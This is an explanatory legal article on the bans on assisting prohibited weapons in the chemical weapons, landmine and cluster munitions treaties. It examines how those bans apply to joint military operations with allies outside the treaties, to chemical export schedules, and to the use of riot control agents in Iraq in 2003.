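# Bans on assisting prohibited weapons, and joint operations with states outside the treaty

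## The shared clause, the three treaties and the states outside them

An assistance ban is a clause in a disarmament treaty that forbids member states to help anyone do what the treaty prohibits. Several weapons treaties contain one, usually with the words "assist, encourage or induce". The clause causes little trouble when nearly every country has joined, but it becomes a problem when a member's closest allies have stayed out, still own the weapon and expect to fight alongside that member. A treaty against certain AI systems would have the same problem if states able to build those systems declined to join.

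The Convention on Cluster Munitions is the 2008 treaty against weapons that scatter small bomblets over a wide area. During a shared air campaign, a tanker crew from a country that has joined the convention might refuel a bomber from an ally that never did. The bomber may be carrying cluster munitions, though the tanker crew has probably not seen the load. Nobody from the tanker's country drops any weapons, but the bomber might not reach its target without the fuel. Governments disagree about whether the tanker's country has then assisted in the use of a banned weapon.

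Canadian parliamentarians heard evidence, published on openparliament.ca, on cases much like this one. One witness argued that soldiers should not risk prosecution for routine duties such as "air-to-air refuelling of fighter aircraft" and sharing intelligence. Another speaker discussed troops on the ground who need air support when the only aircraft overhead carries cluster munitions, and argued that commanders can foresee such a situation and plan their forces to avoid it.

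### What the three treaties ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. Its members may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or make military preparations to use them. They must also destroy their stocks and production plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, sends inspectors to check compliance.

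The Ottawa landmine convention of 1997, also known as the Mine Ban Treaty, covers anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them, touches them or comes near. It does not cover mines designed to be set off by vehicles. Members may not use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer the banned mines, and they have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. The convention took effect on 1 March 1999. Mines and other explosive remnants of war still killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

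The Convention on Cluster Munitions follows the Ottawa model closely and has been in force since 1 August 2010. The Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008), which met in Dublin, defined the weapon as a conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each. The definition excludes weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. The treaty was motivated partly by the wide area these weapons hit and partly by the duds, which lie in the ground and act like landmines. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported at least 1,063 casualties from cluster munitions in 2025. Civilians made up 87 percent of those whose status was recorded.

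### The clause and its ancestors

The ban on assistance is in Article I(1)(d) of the Chemical Weapons Convention and in Article 1(1)(c) of both the Ottawa convention and the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Each treaty lists it in the opening article alongside the bans on use and production, and each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to do any of these things. The drafters thus treated assistance as no less serious an offence than use or production. The wording goes back to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. All five treaties use the verbs "assist", "encourage" and "induce", but the rest of the clause varies.

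| Treaty and article | "In any way"? | Whom a party may not help | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article I | Yes | Any non-nuclear-weapon state | Manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or control over them |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article III | Yes | Any state, group of states or international organisation | Manufacture or otherwise acquire biological weapons |
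| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article I(1)(d) | Yes | Anyone | Any activity prohibited to a party |
| Ottawa convention, Article 1(1)(c) | Yes | Anyone | Any activity prohibited to a party |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, Article 1(1)(c) | No | Anyone | Any activity prohibited to a party |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China). Article I forbids them to help other countries obtain nuclear weapons, but it does not mention help with using them. The Biological Weapons Convention adopted the formula in a treaty whose members all give up the weapon, but its clause also covers only manufacture and acquisition.

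Other treaties widened the ban on assistance. *Staying True to the Ban on Cluster Munitions* (Agule, Cohen and colleagues, 2009) lists six weapons treaties before the cluster convention that prohibit assistance, and does not include the Non-Proliferation Treaty among them. Two of the six, the 1971 treaty against placing nuclear weapons on the seabed and the 1977 convention against environmental modification as a method of war, already banned help with the forbidden acts themselves. The 1971 treaty covered only help to states, and the 1977 convention only help to states, groups of states and international organisations. The Chemical Weapons Convention then used the broadest wording for both who is helped and what they are helped to do. It bans helping "anyone", including companies, armed groups and individuals as well as governments, to engage in "any activity" that a party may not carry out.

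In the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the clause stopped states that had nuclear weapons from helping other states acquire them. Under the Ottawa and cluster munitions conventions, it mostly limits how states that have given up a weapon can work with allies that have kept it. Those allies are often the stronger military partner.

Under the phrase "prohibited to a State Party", whether the assisted act counts as prohibited depends on the duties of the party giving the help. A state outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions does not violate it by dropping a cluster bomb, but a party that assists that state may still do so.

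The cluster convention's clause differs from the Ottawa clause only in omitting "in any way," as Agule and colleagues point out. The omission is weak support for a narrower ban, although a government could argue that negotiators who copied so much of the Ottawa text must have dropped the words for a reason. "In any way" describes the form of help, so its natural effect is to rule out the objection that money or advice, for example, does not count. It does not establish how much help is needed or how close the helper must be to the act, which are the points that decide the tanker case. Agule and colleagues also note that the cluster clause does not limit assistance to direct or active help. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic produced their paper to argue for a broad ban, but the observation about the text is correct. What counts as assistance is a separate legal question, and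 none of the three treaties defines "assist."

### Parties, signatories and non-parties

A State Party, or party, is a state that has agreed to be bound by a treaty, usually by signing and then ratifying it, or by acceding to it later in a single step. A signatory has signed but not ratified. It does not yet have the treaty's full duties, but under the general law of treaties it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A non-party is any state that the treaty does not bind, whether it never joined or has withdrawn.

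Campaigners and officials do not always count a treaty's members in the same way. Human Rights Watch counts 124 member countries of the cluster convention by adding 12 signatories to the 112 parties, but the assistance ban fully binds only the parties.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, an outside state acquires neither obligations nor rights without agreeing to them. As a partial exception, a treaty rule can become customary law, which binds states generally, if enough of them follow it and regard it as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts the ban on using chemical weapons among such rules. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions are much harder to classify as customary law while several of the largest military powers keep both weapons.

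The cluster convention cannot stop an ally outside the treaty from loading its bombers with cluster munitions. Its ban on assistance can still restrict what a party does with the things it controls, such as its tanker aircraft, airfields and staff officers.

A joint operation is military planning, training or fighting that the forces of two or more states carry out together. Interoperability is the ability of those forces to work together using shared procedures, fuel, communications and command. In debates over these treaties, the word has come to refer to the worry that an ally that has joined a treaty will have to refuse tasks, or withdraw people from a shared headquarters, whenever a banned weapon might be involved. *Basic Background Information* (2026), by the secretariat of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, describes the assistance ban as relevant to interoperability within military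 alliances.

Concern about joint operations dates back to the Ottawa convention. Some states responded with an interpretive declaration, a formal statement of how a government understands a provision. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* page reproduces Canada's declaration on combined operations with non-parties, dated 3 December 1997, the day Canada signed and ratified. Negotiators of the cluster convention wrote a separate provision, Article 21, which Human Rights Watch (2010) summarises as allowing joint operations even with states that reserve the right to use the weapon. The most disputed point in the treaty is how much of the assistance ban still applies during those operations.

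### Who is in and who is out

In 2025, nearly every state was a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had 193 parties. Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had neither signed nor ratified it. All 32 members of NATO, the alliance of North American and European states, are parties, so joint operations among them do not involve a state outside the convention.

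In *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty* (2026), the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit counted 162 parties to the Ottawa convention in May 2026, including Lebanon, for which the treaty entered into force on 1 November. It counted 35 states outside the convention, five of them former parties. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Iran, Israel, Egypt and both Koreas never joined.

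The cluster convention had 112 parties and 12 signatories in September 2026; Vanuatu was the latest to join, in September 2025. Another 73 or so states have neither signed nor acceded, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Ukraine, Brazil and both Koreas. In the country lists of the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), nine NATO members, more than a quarter of the alliance, are outside the convention: Estonia, Finland, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Türkiye and the United States.

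The Cluster Munition Coalition named five of these nine (Greece, Poland, Romania, Türkiye and the United States) among 17 countries that still produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to. A year later Human Rights Watch reported evidence of actual production in Poland and Romania, and disclosed plans by the United States and Türkiye to transfer the weapons to Ukraine. It also found no confirmed use by any party since the convention's adoption in 2008. The states it named as users between mid-2025 and mid-2026 (Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine) are all non-parties. Because the parties apparently do not use cluster munitions themselves, their remaining connection to the weapons is through the help they give others, which the assistance ban governs.

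Until 2025 no state had left the cluster convention, and the United States was the only NATO member outside the Ottawa convention. Then Russia's neighbours began to leave, citing the threat from Russia. Both conventions require six months' notice of withdrawal.

| State | Convention it left | Date of notice | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
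| Estonia | Ottawa | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Ottawa | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Ottawa | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Ottawa | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Ottawa | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania is still the only state to have withdrawn from the cluster convention. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined it. The number of NATO members outside the Ottawa convention rose from one to six in eight weeks, and all six are outside the cluster convention too. Greece, Romania and Türkiye are parties to the convention on landmines but not the one on cluster munitions, so whether an ally counts as an outsider depends on the weapon. Since the winter of 2025–26, troops from allied countries that remain parties to the Ottawa convention have trained in the Baltic states and Poland with hosts who may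 now lawfully lay mines.

Ukraine's position is harder to classify. It is a party to the Ottawa convention, which does not let a withdrawal take effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict. Instead of withdrawing, Ukraine notified the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation as of 17 July. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls the suspension unlawful under the treaty, and the official count of 162 parties still includes Ukraine.

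## What it takes to assist, encourage or induce

The tanker crew in the earlier example supplies fuel, so "assist" fits its conduct. A party can also break the assistance ban without supplying anything, because the clause covers encouraging and inducing. The treaties define none of the three verbs.

In ordinary usage, to assist is to help, to encourage is to urge, and to induce is to persuade with a promise or a threat. Australia defined all three terms when it ratified the Ottawa convention in 1999. According to Human Rights Watch's *The Prohibition on Assistance in the Mine Ban Treaty (Article 1)* (2009), Australia took "encourage" to mean an actual request for a banned act and "induce" to mean offering threats or incentives to obtain one, and it limited "assist" to direct physical participation, which is much narrower than the ordinary meaning.

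The verbs also differ in whether the other party has already decided to act. A 2014 commentary on the Chemical Weapons Convention by Walter Krutzsch, Eric Myjer and Ralf Trapp describes assistance as help to anyone "resolved to engage in such prohibited activity". Trittenbach (2024) quotes the passage in *Military Support to Ukraine and Obligations to Attach Conditions*, a legal memorandum from Leiden University. On that description, an officer who talks a hesitant ally into dropping cluster munitions has induced the act but not assisted it, because the ally had not yet decided. Agule and colleagues observed that official interpretations usually concentrate on "assist" and often ignore the other verbs.

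### The elements of a breach

A breach of the assistance ban has five elements: an act by the party, a recipient, a prohibited activity, a causal link between the act and the activity, and a state of mind. The treaty texts are fairly clear about the recipient and the activity but give little guidance on the other three.

Commentators therefore borrow from the general law on complicity between states. Its main rule is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of independent legal experts, adopted in 2001. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for aiding or assisting another state's internationally wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and would itself have acted wrongfully by committing it. The International Court of Justice held in 2007 that Article 16 reflects customary law.

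Stuart Casey-Maslen's commentary on the Ottawa convention treats assistance as material support, such as blueprints or mine components. The commentary on chemical weapons adds intellectual support, money and help with concealment. It is less clear whether a party can assist by doing nothing, such as by failing to stop an ally from loading cluster bombs at an airfield the party controls. Agule and colleagues count such "passive assistance" as a breach. *Aiding and Assisting*, Moynihan's 2016 Chatham House study for governments, reports that the traditional view of Article 16 excludes omissions, although the legal scholar Helmut Aust and others have questioned it. The view that omissions count is most persuasive where the party runs the airfield and could refuse.

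The bans cover assistance to "anyone", a term that extends well beyond governments. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement*, the same word in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons includes alliances and international organisations. Article 16, by contrast, applies only between states. As Moynihan explains, a state that arms a rebel group falls under it only if the group's acts count legally as those of another state, and the International Court of Justice has set a strict test for that. Austria nevertheless invoked Article 16 in 2013, when it argued against lifting a European arms embargo to supply the Syrian opposition.

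Helping an ally produce or stockpile the weapon is as much a breach as helping the ally use it. According to *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (Corsi and Rogers 2008), a memorandum for delegates in Dublin, Japan proposed during the cluster munitions negotiations to ban only help with developing, producing or obtaining the weapon. The final text kept the words "any activity", but it does not settle whether the activity must take place. Under Article 16, the helper is not responsible until the other state has committed the wrongful act. The same condition makes sense for "assist", but a party could plausibly breach the ban on encouragement by urging an ally to use the weapon, even if the ally never does.

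**The causal link.** According to the ICRC (International Committee of the Red Cross), it is understood that a causal link must connect the help with the prohibited activity. Commentators disagree about how close the link must be. Under Casey-Maslen's test, from a 2005 commentary that Corsi and Rogers quote, a party may give logistical support to a non-party that generally uses landmines, provided the support is not for "any specific operation involving anti-personnel mines". Treating a soldier injured while laying mines is also permissible, because it does not help to lay them. Agule and colleagues propose a wider test, under which any act or omission that "proximately contributes" to the activity is enough, including indirect help. Trittenbach would find a sufficient link where the recipient uses supplied equipment, such as F-16 fighters, to deliver cluster munitions, or uses supplied money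 to buy them.

For Article 16, the International Law Commission's commentary requires help that "contributed significantly" to the wrongful act, though the act need not have been impossible without it. Moynihan's example at the upper end is an airbase where another state refuels its aircraft on the way to an unlawful attack. At the lower end, Moynihan doubts that it would be enough for a state to donate ten jeeps to a foreign police force for traffic duty if the police then used their other jeeps to commit abuses elsewhere. An analysis on Just Security, an online law forum, suggests that even modest support might make a state responsible, whereas criminal law may require a "substantial effect". The Commission's commentary also mentions help that was "only an incidental factor", but in a discussion of how much compensation a helper owes, so the passage is weak evidence for a lower threshold.

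The assistance ban does not mention knowledge or intent. Article 16 mentions knowledge, but the Commission's commentary adds that the helper must have "intended" to facilitate the wrongful conduct, and lawyers have argued over the difference ever since. Those who favour an intent requirement fear that a knowledge test alone would deter states from cooperating. Their opponents reply that governments almost never announce an unlawful aim, so a requirement to prove one would be unworkable.

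Moynihan concludes that Article 16 requires intent, but that knowledge can count as intent. She takes this from the statute of the International Criminal Court, under which a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A state that is virtually certain of the unlawful use therefore cannot defend itself by saying it had another purpose. Aust and Georg Nolte came close to this position in 2009, writing that sufficient knowledge can sometimes offset a lack of intent.

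Suspicion is harder to classify. Moynihan would treat "wilful blindness", a deliberate effort to avoid learning of illegality despite credible evidence of it, as knowledge. Carelessness is not enough. The Netherlands proposed making a state responsible under Article 16 if it "should have known" the circumstances, but the Commission did not adopt the proposal. Courts can still infer knowledge from the facts. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice found that Albania must have known about mines laid in its waters, because nobody could have laid them so close to the coast unnoticed.

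According to Moynihan, a state's knowledge includes what is known by any person or group whose acts are legally attributable to it, not just by the person who performs the act. The tanker crew may not know what the bomber is carrying, while a colleague from the same country has seen the loading plan at the air headquarters. The crew's ignorance would be a good defence in a criminal court, but their government could not rely on it.

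None of these tests for Article 16 automatically governs the treaty clause. The Commission generally left questions of fault to the rule a state is accused of breaking, and the treaty's phrase "never under any circumstances" could support a very strict standard. The strictest version would make a party liable even when an ally lied to it about a bomb load, which is hard to defend. It is more reasonable to read the clause as requiring some knowledge, but that reading has to be justified as an interpretation of the treaty.

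### Why Article 16 may not apply

The most important difference between Article 16 and the assistance ban concerns the conduct of the state that receives the help. Trittenbach examines this difference using Dutch military aid to Ukraine. The Netherlands is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but Ukraine is not.

1. Article 16 makes a helper responsible only if the assisted state commits an internationally wrongful act.
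2. Ukraine has not consented to the convention, so it does not breach it by acquiring, storing or using cluster munitions.
3. Unless Ukraine breaks some other rule in the process, it has committed no wrongful act, and the Netherlands cannot be complicit in one. It makes no difference that the same conduct would be unlawful for the Netherlands, because Article 16 requires both.
4. The convention separately forbids the Netherlands to assist anyone with an activity "prohibited to a State Party", and Ukraine's own duties do not come into it.
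5. The Netherlands can therefore violate the convention by helping Ukraine do something that is lawful for Ukraine.

The argument is sound. The treaties need the clause because the general law would not stop a party from helping an ally to use a weapon that the ally never renounced. The Commission notes in its commentary that various specific rules against assistance exist and do not depend on the general principle in Article 16.

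The exception in step 3 is broad. Firing cluster munitions into a town may violate the general ban on indiscriminate attacks, which binds every state and applies whatever the weapon. A country that knowingly helped with such an attack could then be responsible under Article 16. With chemical weapons, the use itself is a breach, because the customary ban also binds non-parties. The Commission's examples include Iran's 1984 protest that British aid to Iraq had included chemical weapons, which Britain denied. If Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa convention is invalid, any use of anti-personnel mines by Ukraine is also a breach, and Article 16 applies to its helpers.

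The difference would also matter at the International Court of Justice, which will not decide a case if it must first rule on whether an absent state acted lawfully. This principle can block a claim under Article 16, which depends on the assisted state having acted unlawfully. A claim under the treaty clause should be easier to bring, since the court would need to establish only that the non-party used the weapon and that the party helped.

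### The duty to ensure respect

A second general rule may restrict help to a non-party. Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for those conventions, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war. In 1986 the International Court of Justice applied this duty to American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. At a minimum, the duty requires a state not to encourage or assist violations by others.

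The ICRC's 2016 commentary on the conventions goes further. As Moynihan summarises it, states must also act to prevent violations when there is a foreseeable risk of them. According to the commentary, this duty is particularly strong for a state that finances, equips or trains another's forces or plans operations with them, because such a state is in a "unique position" to influence them. If an ally has repeatedly used a certain type of rocket to attack civilians, a supplier must, under this reading, stop delivering those rockets, even though the ally could use the next batch lawfully. Article 16 would apply only if the supplier knew, or was virtually certain, that the ally would misuse that batch. Governments and scholars dispute how far the preventive duty extends, but the Netherlands has accepted part of it. When asked whether the United States had used Dutch intelligence in drone strikes,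 the government said it would have to reconsider sharing intelligence if it knew that a partner was using it to violate international law.

Trittenbach relies on this duty to argue that the Netherlands should press Ukraine not to use cluster munitions, for instance by attaching conditions to Dutch military aid. In her view the duty extends to all the humanitarian law that binds the Netherlands, including the cluster convention. The duty is weakest when applied to that convention, because a state can hardly "ensure respect" by Ukraine for a treaty that Ukraine has not joined. It is much easier to apply to attacks that would be unlawful with any weapon. She also relies on Article 21(2) of the convention, which is a firmer basis because it expressly requires parties to make their "best efforts" to discourage non-parties from using cluster munitions. Both duties require only effort, so a party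 that tries seriously and fails has not broken them.

### Five acts and four thresholds

The choice of threshold decides which everyday military tasks a party must refuse. Five acts, all during an air campaign alongside a non-party that drops cluster munitions on some of its missions, show how much depends on it:

- **General fuel supply.** The party fills the ally's main fuel depot, knowing that a few of the aircraft that draw on it will carry cluster munitions.
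- **Refuelling a loaded bomber.** A tanker crew has been told that the bomber is carrying cluster munitions, and the bomber cannot reach its target without the fuel.
- **Passing target coordinates.** An intelligence officer reports the position of an enemy battery. The ally chooses the munition and attacks with cluster bombs.
- **Planning a strike.** A staff officer helps to write a plan that specifies cluster munitions.
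- **Asking for the weapon.** A ground commander requests cluster munitions by name, and the ally drops them.

The table applies each threshold separately. "Intent" is defined narrowly here, as wanting the weapon to be used, because under Moynihan's broader definition it would give nearly the same results as knowledge. "Direct link" is Casey-Maslen's requirement that the help go to a specific operation involving the weapon.

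| Act | Knowledge | Intent | Significant contribution | Direct link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General fuel supply | Only if knowing about some flights is enough | No | Unlikely | No |
| Refuelling a loaded bomber | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Passing target coordinates | Only if the officer knows which munition the ally will use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planning a strike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asking for the weapon | Yes | Yes | Only if the request affects the ally's choice | Yes |

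Intent is too narrow a test for a ban on assistance. It covers the planner and the commander who asks for the weapon, but not the tanker crew that wants only to keep an allied aircraft flying. Moynihan observes that a helping state is more likely to be indifferent to an illegal act than to desire it, and the same is surely true of allies in a joint campaign. If indifference were a defence, the ban would have little effect on joint operations.

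A test of knowledge alone is too broad if general awareness of the ally's habits is enough to meet it. Selling fuel to a military known to own cluster munitions would then be a breach, as would most other cooperation with it. Even campaigners who want a broad ban do not go that far. Human Rights Watch says it is widely accepted that "mere participation" in joint operations is lawful, but it counts identifying targets for cluster munition attacks and calling in such attacks as assistance.

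The significant contribution test works for fuel and coordinates but works poorly for requests. If an ally had already decided to use cluster munitions, the commander's request may have contributed nothing. Article 16 has the same weakness, because on the usual view it does not cover mere encouragement. This matters little under the treaties, since a request for the weapon falls under "encourage" whether or not it also assists.

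"Assist" is best read as requiring both a direct link to the prohibited act and knowledge of it. This reading allows general fuel supply and cooperation unconnected with the weapon, but forbids refuelling a bomber loaded with it. Military lawyers in states outside the treaties have expected something similar. Corsi and Rogers quote an American military handbook warning that the Ottawa clause might affect coalition partners' ability to take part in "air-to-air refueling, transport, or even mission planning".

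This combination makes sharing target coordinates the hardest case, because the outcome depends on what the officer knows about the ally's choice of munition. It also gives a government a reason not to ask which munition the ally will use. The rule on wilful blindness limits this tactic only where there is already credible evidence of cluster munition use, such as a published loading policy or a series of earlier strikes on the same kind of target.

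### The missing words "in any way"

Some states attach weight to the phrase "in any way", which the assistance clause of the Convention on Cluster Munitions lacks. When governments negotiated the 2017 nuclear weapons ban, Bangladesh said that "in any way" especially captured the breadth of the prohibition. If so, a lawyer might argue that the cluster convention's ban on assistance is narrower.

The drafting history does not support that argument. Corsi and Rogers trace the phrase "in any way" to the first draft of the convention, circulated in Lima in May 2007, and note that the next draft, in Vienna that December, omitted it. The main dispute over joint operations broke out in Wellington two months later, when worried governments still considered the shortened clause too broad. Japan wanted to exclude help with use, and the United Kingdom proposed deleting the whole clause. Neither proposal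 would have made sense if the deletion in Vienna had already solved these governments' problem. The treaties on seabed weapons and environmental modification also ban assistance without the words "in any way", so the shorter wording was not new.

The omission also makes little practical difference, since the ordinary meaning of "assist" already includes advice and information. No result in the table depends on the extra words. Stop Explosive Investments' *Updated ICRC checklist for CMC implementation* notes that the 2010 Oxford commentary on the convention, which Casey-Maslen edited with Gro Nystuen, left the scope of assistance for later state practice to clarify.

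## Chemical weapons: a ban on assistance with few states left outside

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans assistance as broadly as the Ottawa convention does, but the ban seldom causes problems for allies who plan operations together, because almost all of them belong to the treaty. The *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) lists only four states outside the treaty on 15 August 2025: Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan. Israel and South Sudan sent observers to the members' previous annual conference, and Egyptian diplomats stay in contact with OPCW staff. North Korea did not formally respond to any approach during the year.

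Some of these states cooperate with the armed forces of parties. Israel and Egypt have close military ties with the United States, and North Korea has sent troops to fight for Russia. The assistance ban affects such cooperation only if it contributes to a chemical weapons activity. An American officer can plan an exercise with the Egyptian army, for example, but the ban forbids Russia to help North Korea make nerve agents in return for its soldiers. An allied staff officer could find cluster munitions in a loading plan, but is unlikely to find chemical weapons there because neither Israel nor Egypt acknowledges having them.

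### Trade rules

The states outside the convention matter more for trade than for military planning. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in dyeing textiles but is also a precursor of mustard gas. If governments had only the assistance ban, they would have to decide for each sale what the exporter knew and whether the shipment would contribute enough to a weapon. The convention avoids most of this work by sorting chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with a fixed export rule for each.

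The rules are in Parts VI to VIII of the Verification Annex in the official treaty text, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The examples in the table come from a chapter on trade controls, also titled *Chemical Weapons Convention*, by two OPCW officials, Rautenbach and Kumar.

| List | Type of chemical | Examples | Exports to non-parties | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents and final-stage precursors, with little or no permitted use | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas | Banned | 29 April 1997 |
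| Schedule 2 | Significant risk, but no large-scale commercial production | Thiodiglycol (textile dyeing), DMMP (flame retardant) | Banned | 29 April 2000 (end-use certificate required before then) |
| Schedule 3 | Some risk, with possible large-scale commercial production | Phosgene (plastics), triethanolamine (cosmetics, cement) | Allowed with an end-use certificate | 29 April 1997 |

A party may send Schedule 1 chemicals to another party only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third state. Both governments must normally notify the OPCW at least 30 days ahead. Parties also may not produce, acquire, keep or use these chemicals outside the territory of parties, which limits military cooperation. For example, a chemical defence unit could not take a sample of sarin to Egypt, which is not a party, for a joint decontamination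 exercise, even for purely protective purposes.

The Schedule 2 ban covers imports as well as exports, so a party's companies may not buy these chemicals from a non-party. In May 2000, a few weeks after the ban took effect, the parties exempted certain products with low concentrations of Schedule 2 chemicals, along with consumer goods packaged for retail sale.

For a Schedule 3 chemical, the exporting state must obtain a certificate from the government of the recipient state; a promise from the buyer is not enough. The certificate must contain five things:

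- an assurance that the chemicals will serve only purposes the convention permits
- an assurance that nobody will re-transfer them
- their types and quantities
- their end uses
- the names and addresses of the end users

The exporting state must also take any other measures needed to ensure peaceful use. The convention required its members to consider after five years, in 2002, whether to restrict these sales further. Rautenbach and Kumar, writing in about 2023, still describe the sales as permitted.

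Under the Schedule 2 rule, a customs officer needs to know only which chemical is being shipped and whether the destination country is a party. If a German company sold DMMP to an Egyptian furniture-maker, the sale would be unlawful even if all of it were used in sofas. The sale would not breach the assistance ban, because it would not contribute to a weapon and the seller would have no reason to think it would. The rule therefore blocks some harmless trade, but officials can apply it quickly and exporters cannot avoid it by pleading ignorance.

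The ban on Schedule 2 exports to non-parties has a serious weakness in that it depends on whether the buyer's country has joined the convention, however that country behaves. It stopped covering Syria when Syria joined in 2013. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, OPCW investigations later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. To stop sales to Syria in those years, other governments had to rely on the convention's general prohibitions, including the assistance ban, and on their own sanctions.

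The schedules can also lag behind the weapons. A toxic chemical can be a chemical weapon without appearing on them. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the three. The Novichok nerve agents were added to Schedule 1 on 7 June 2020, two years after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. This was the first change to the schedules since the convention took effect. Even before the addition, helping someone make a Novichok weapon breached the assistance ban, but no automatic export rule applied.

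Schedule 3 exports also require some judgement. A recipient government can sign a false certificate, and an exporting state with good reason to doubt it still has to decide whether to let the shipment go. Checking afterwards is difficult. Each party reports every year how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it traded with each country, and OPCW staff compare the exporting and importing states' figures. Mismatches are a long-standing problem, sometimes because of clerical errors or shipments that cross the end of the year. When the buyer is in a non-party, OPCW staff have no second report to compare.

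Rautenbach and Kumar credit the trade measures with encouraging states to join the convention. This is plausible, since a state that joins regains access to Schedule 2 chemicals, but they give no figures. Israel, Egypt and North Korea have stayed out since the trade ban began in 2000, so the measures have not been enough to persuade them.

### Riot control agents and the 2003 Iraq war

The main problem for joint operations under this treaty arises between parties, over riot control agents such as CS, the tear gas that many police forces carry. The convention defines these agents as chemicals not listed in its schedules that rapidly cause irritation or disabling effects, which disappear soon after exposure ends. Parties may use them for law enforcement, "including domestic riot control purposes", but not "as a method of warfare". The treaty does not define "method of warfare", and the United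 States reads it more narrowly than many of its allies do.

American policy rests on Executive Order 11850, which President Gerald Ford signed in 1975. The order renounces first use of riot control agents in war, except in defensive situations to save lives. As the Arms Control Association's *Military Authorized to Use Riot Control Agents in Iraq* explains, it lists four cases in which troops may use them with the president's approval:

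- in areas under direct American military control, for example against rioting prisoners of war
- where an enemy uses civilians to mask or screen attacks
- on rescue missions
- to protect convoys behind the combat zone from civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitaries

On 5 February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told a congressional committee that he was trying to write rules of engagement within the "straitjacket" of the treaty. Dworkin (2003), in *Could the United States Use Riot Control Gas Against Iraq?*, quotes Rumsfeld's example of enemy troops firing from a cave in Afghanistan with women and children inside, where he considered riot control gas "perfectly appropriate". In March, Victoria Clarke, an assistant secretary of defense, made the legal argument in a letter to a British newspaper that defensive use to save lives was not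 a method of warfare.

Peter Herby of the ICRC and Julian Perry Robinson, a British specialist on chemical weapons, disagreed, arguing that the phrase covers any engagement with enemy combatants during an armed conflict, whether offensive or defensive. Perry Robinson accepted that American troops could use the gas on rioting prisoners, or for law enforcement in territory they effectively controlled. The disagreement was therefore over situations like the cave, where soldiers would use gas on fighters and civilians together. The critics have the stronger argument on the text, because armies fight defensively as well as offensively and the treaty makes no exception for defence. The American reading has a humanitarian purpose, since soldiers who cannot use gas in the cave may use explosives instead.

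British ministers had to say what their forces could do alongside the Americans. The question had been easier in the 1991 Gulf War, before the convention existed. The Earl of Arran told the House of Lords, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, that the American commander could use CS in restricted circumstances to protect lives, whereas chemical weapons "are designed to kill".

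Alan Simpson, a Labour MP, raised the question of joint operations on 13 February 2003, when he asked Foreign Secretary Jack Straw to confirm that British troops would take no part in operations involving the "non-lethal" agents Rumsfeld had discussed. Straw's whole answer, reproduced on a fellow MP's web page (Jones, 2003), was that Simpson was probably "talking about CS spray, which our own police use". Canada's House of Commons discussed Rumsfeld's remarks on the same day, and a speaker quoted by openparliament.ca was convinced that the United States would "always live up to its international obligations".

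On 25 February, Foreign Office minister Mike O'Brien made the legal position a little clearer, stating in Hansard (2003) that the ban on riot control agents as a method of warfare "applies in any armed conflict". On 3 March, Lynne Jones asked Defence Secretary Geoff Hoon whether he would withdraw British troops from military action in which an ally used chemical weapons. Hoon replied in Hansard only that Britain's NATO allies were parties to the convention and had renounced such weapons.

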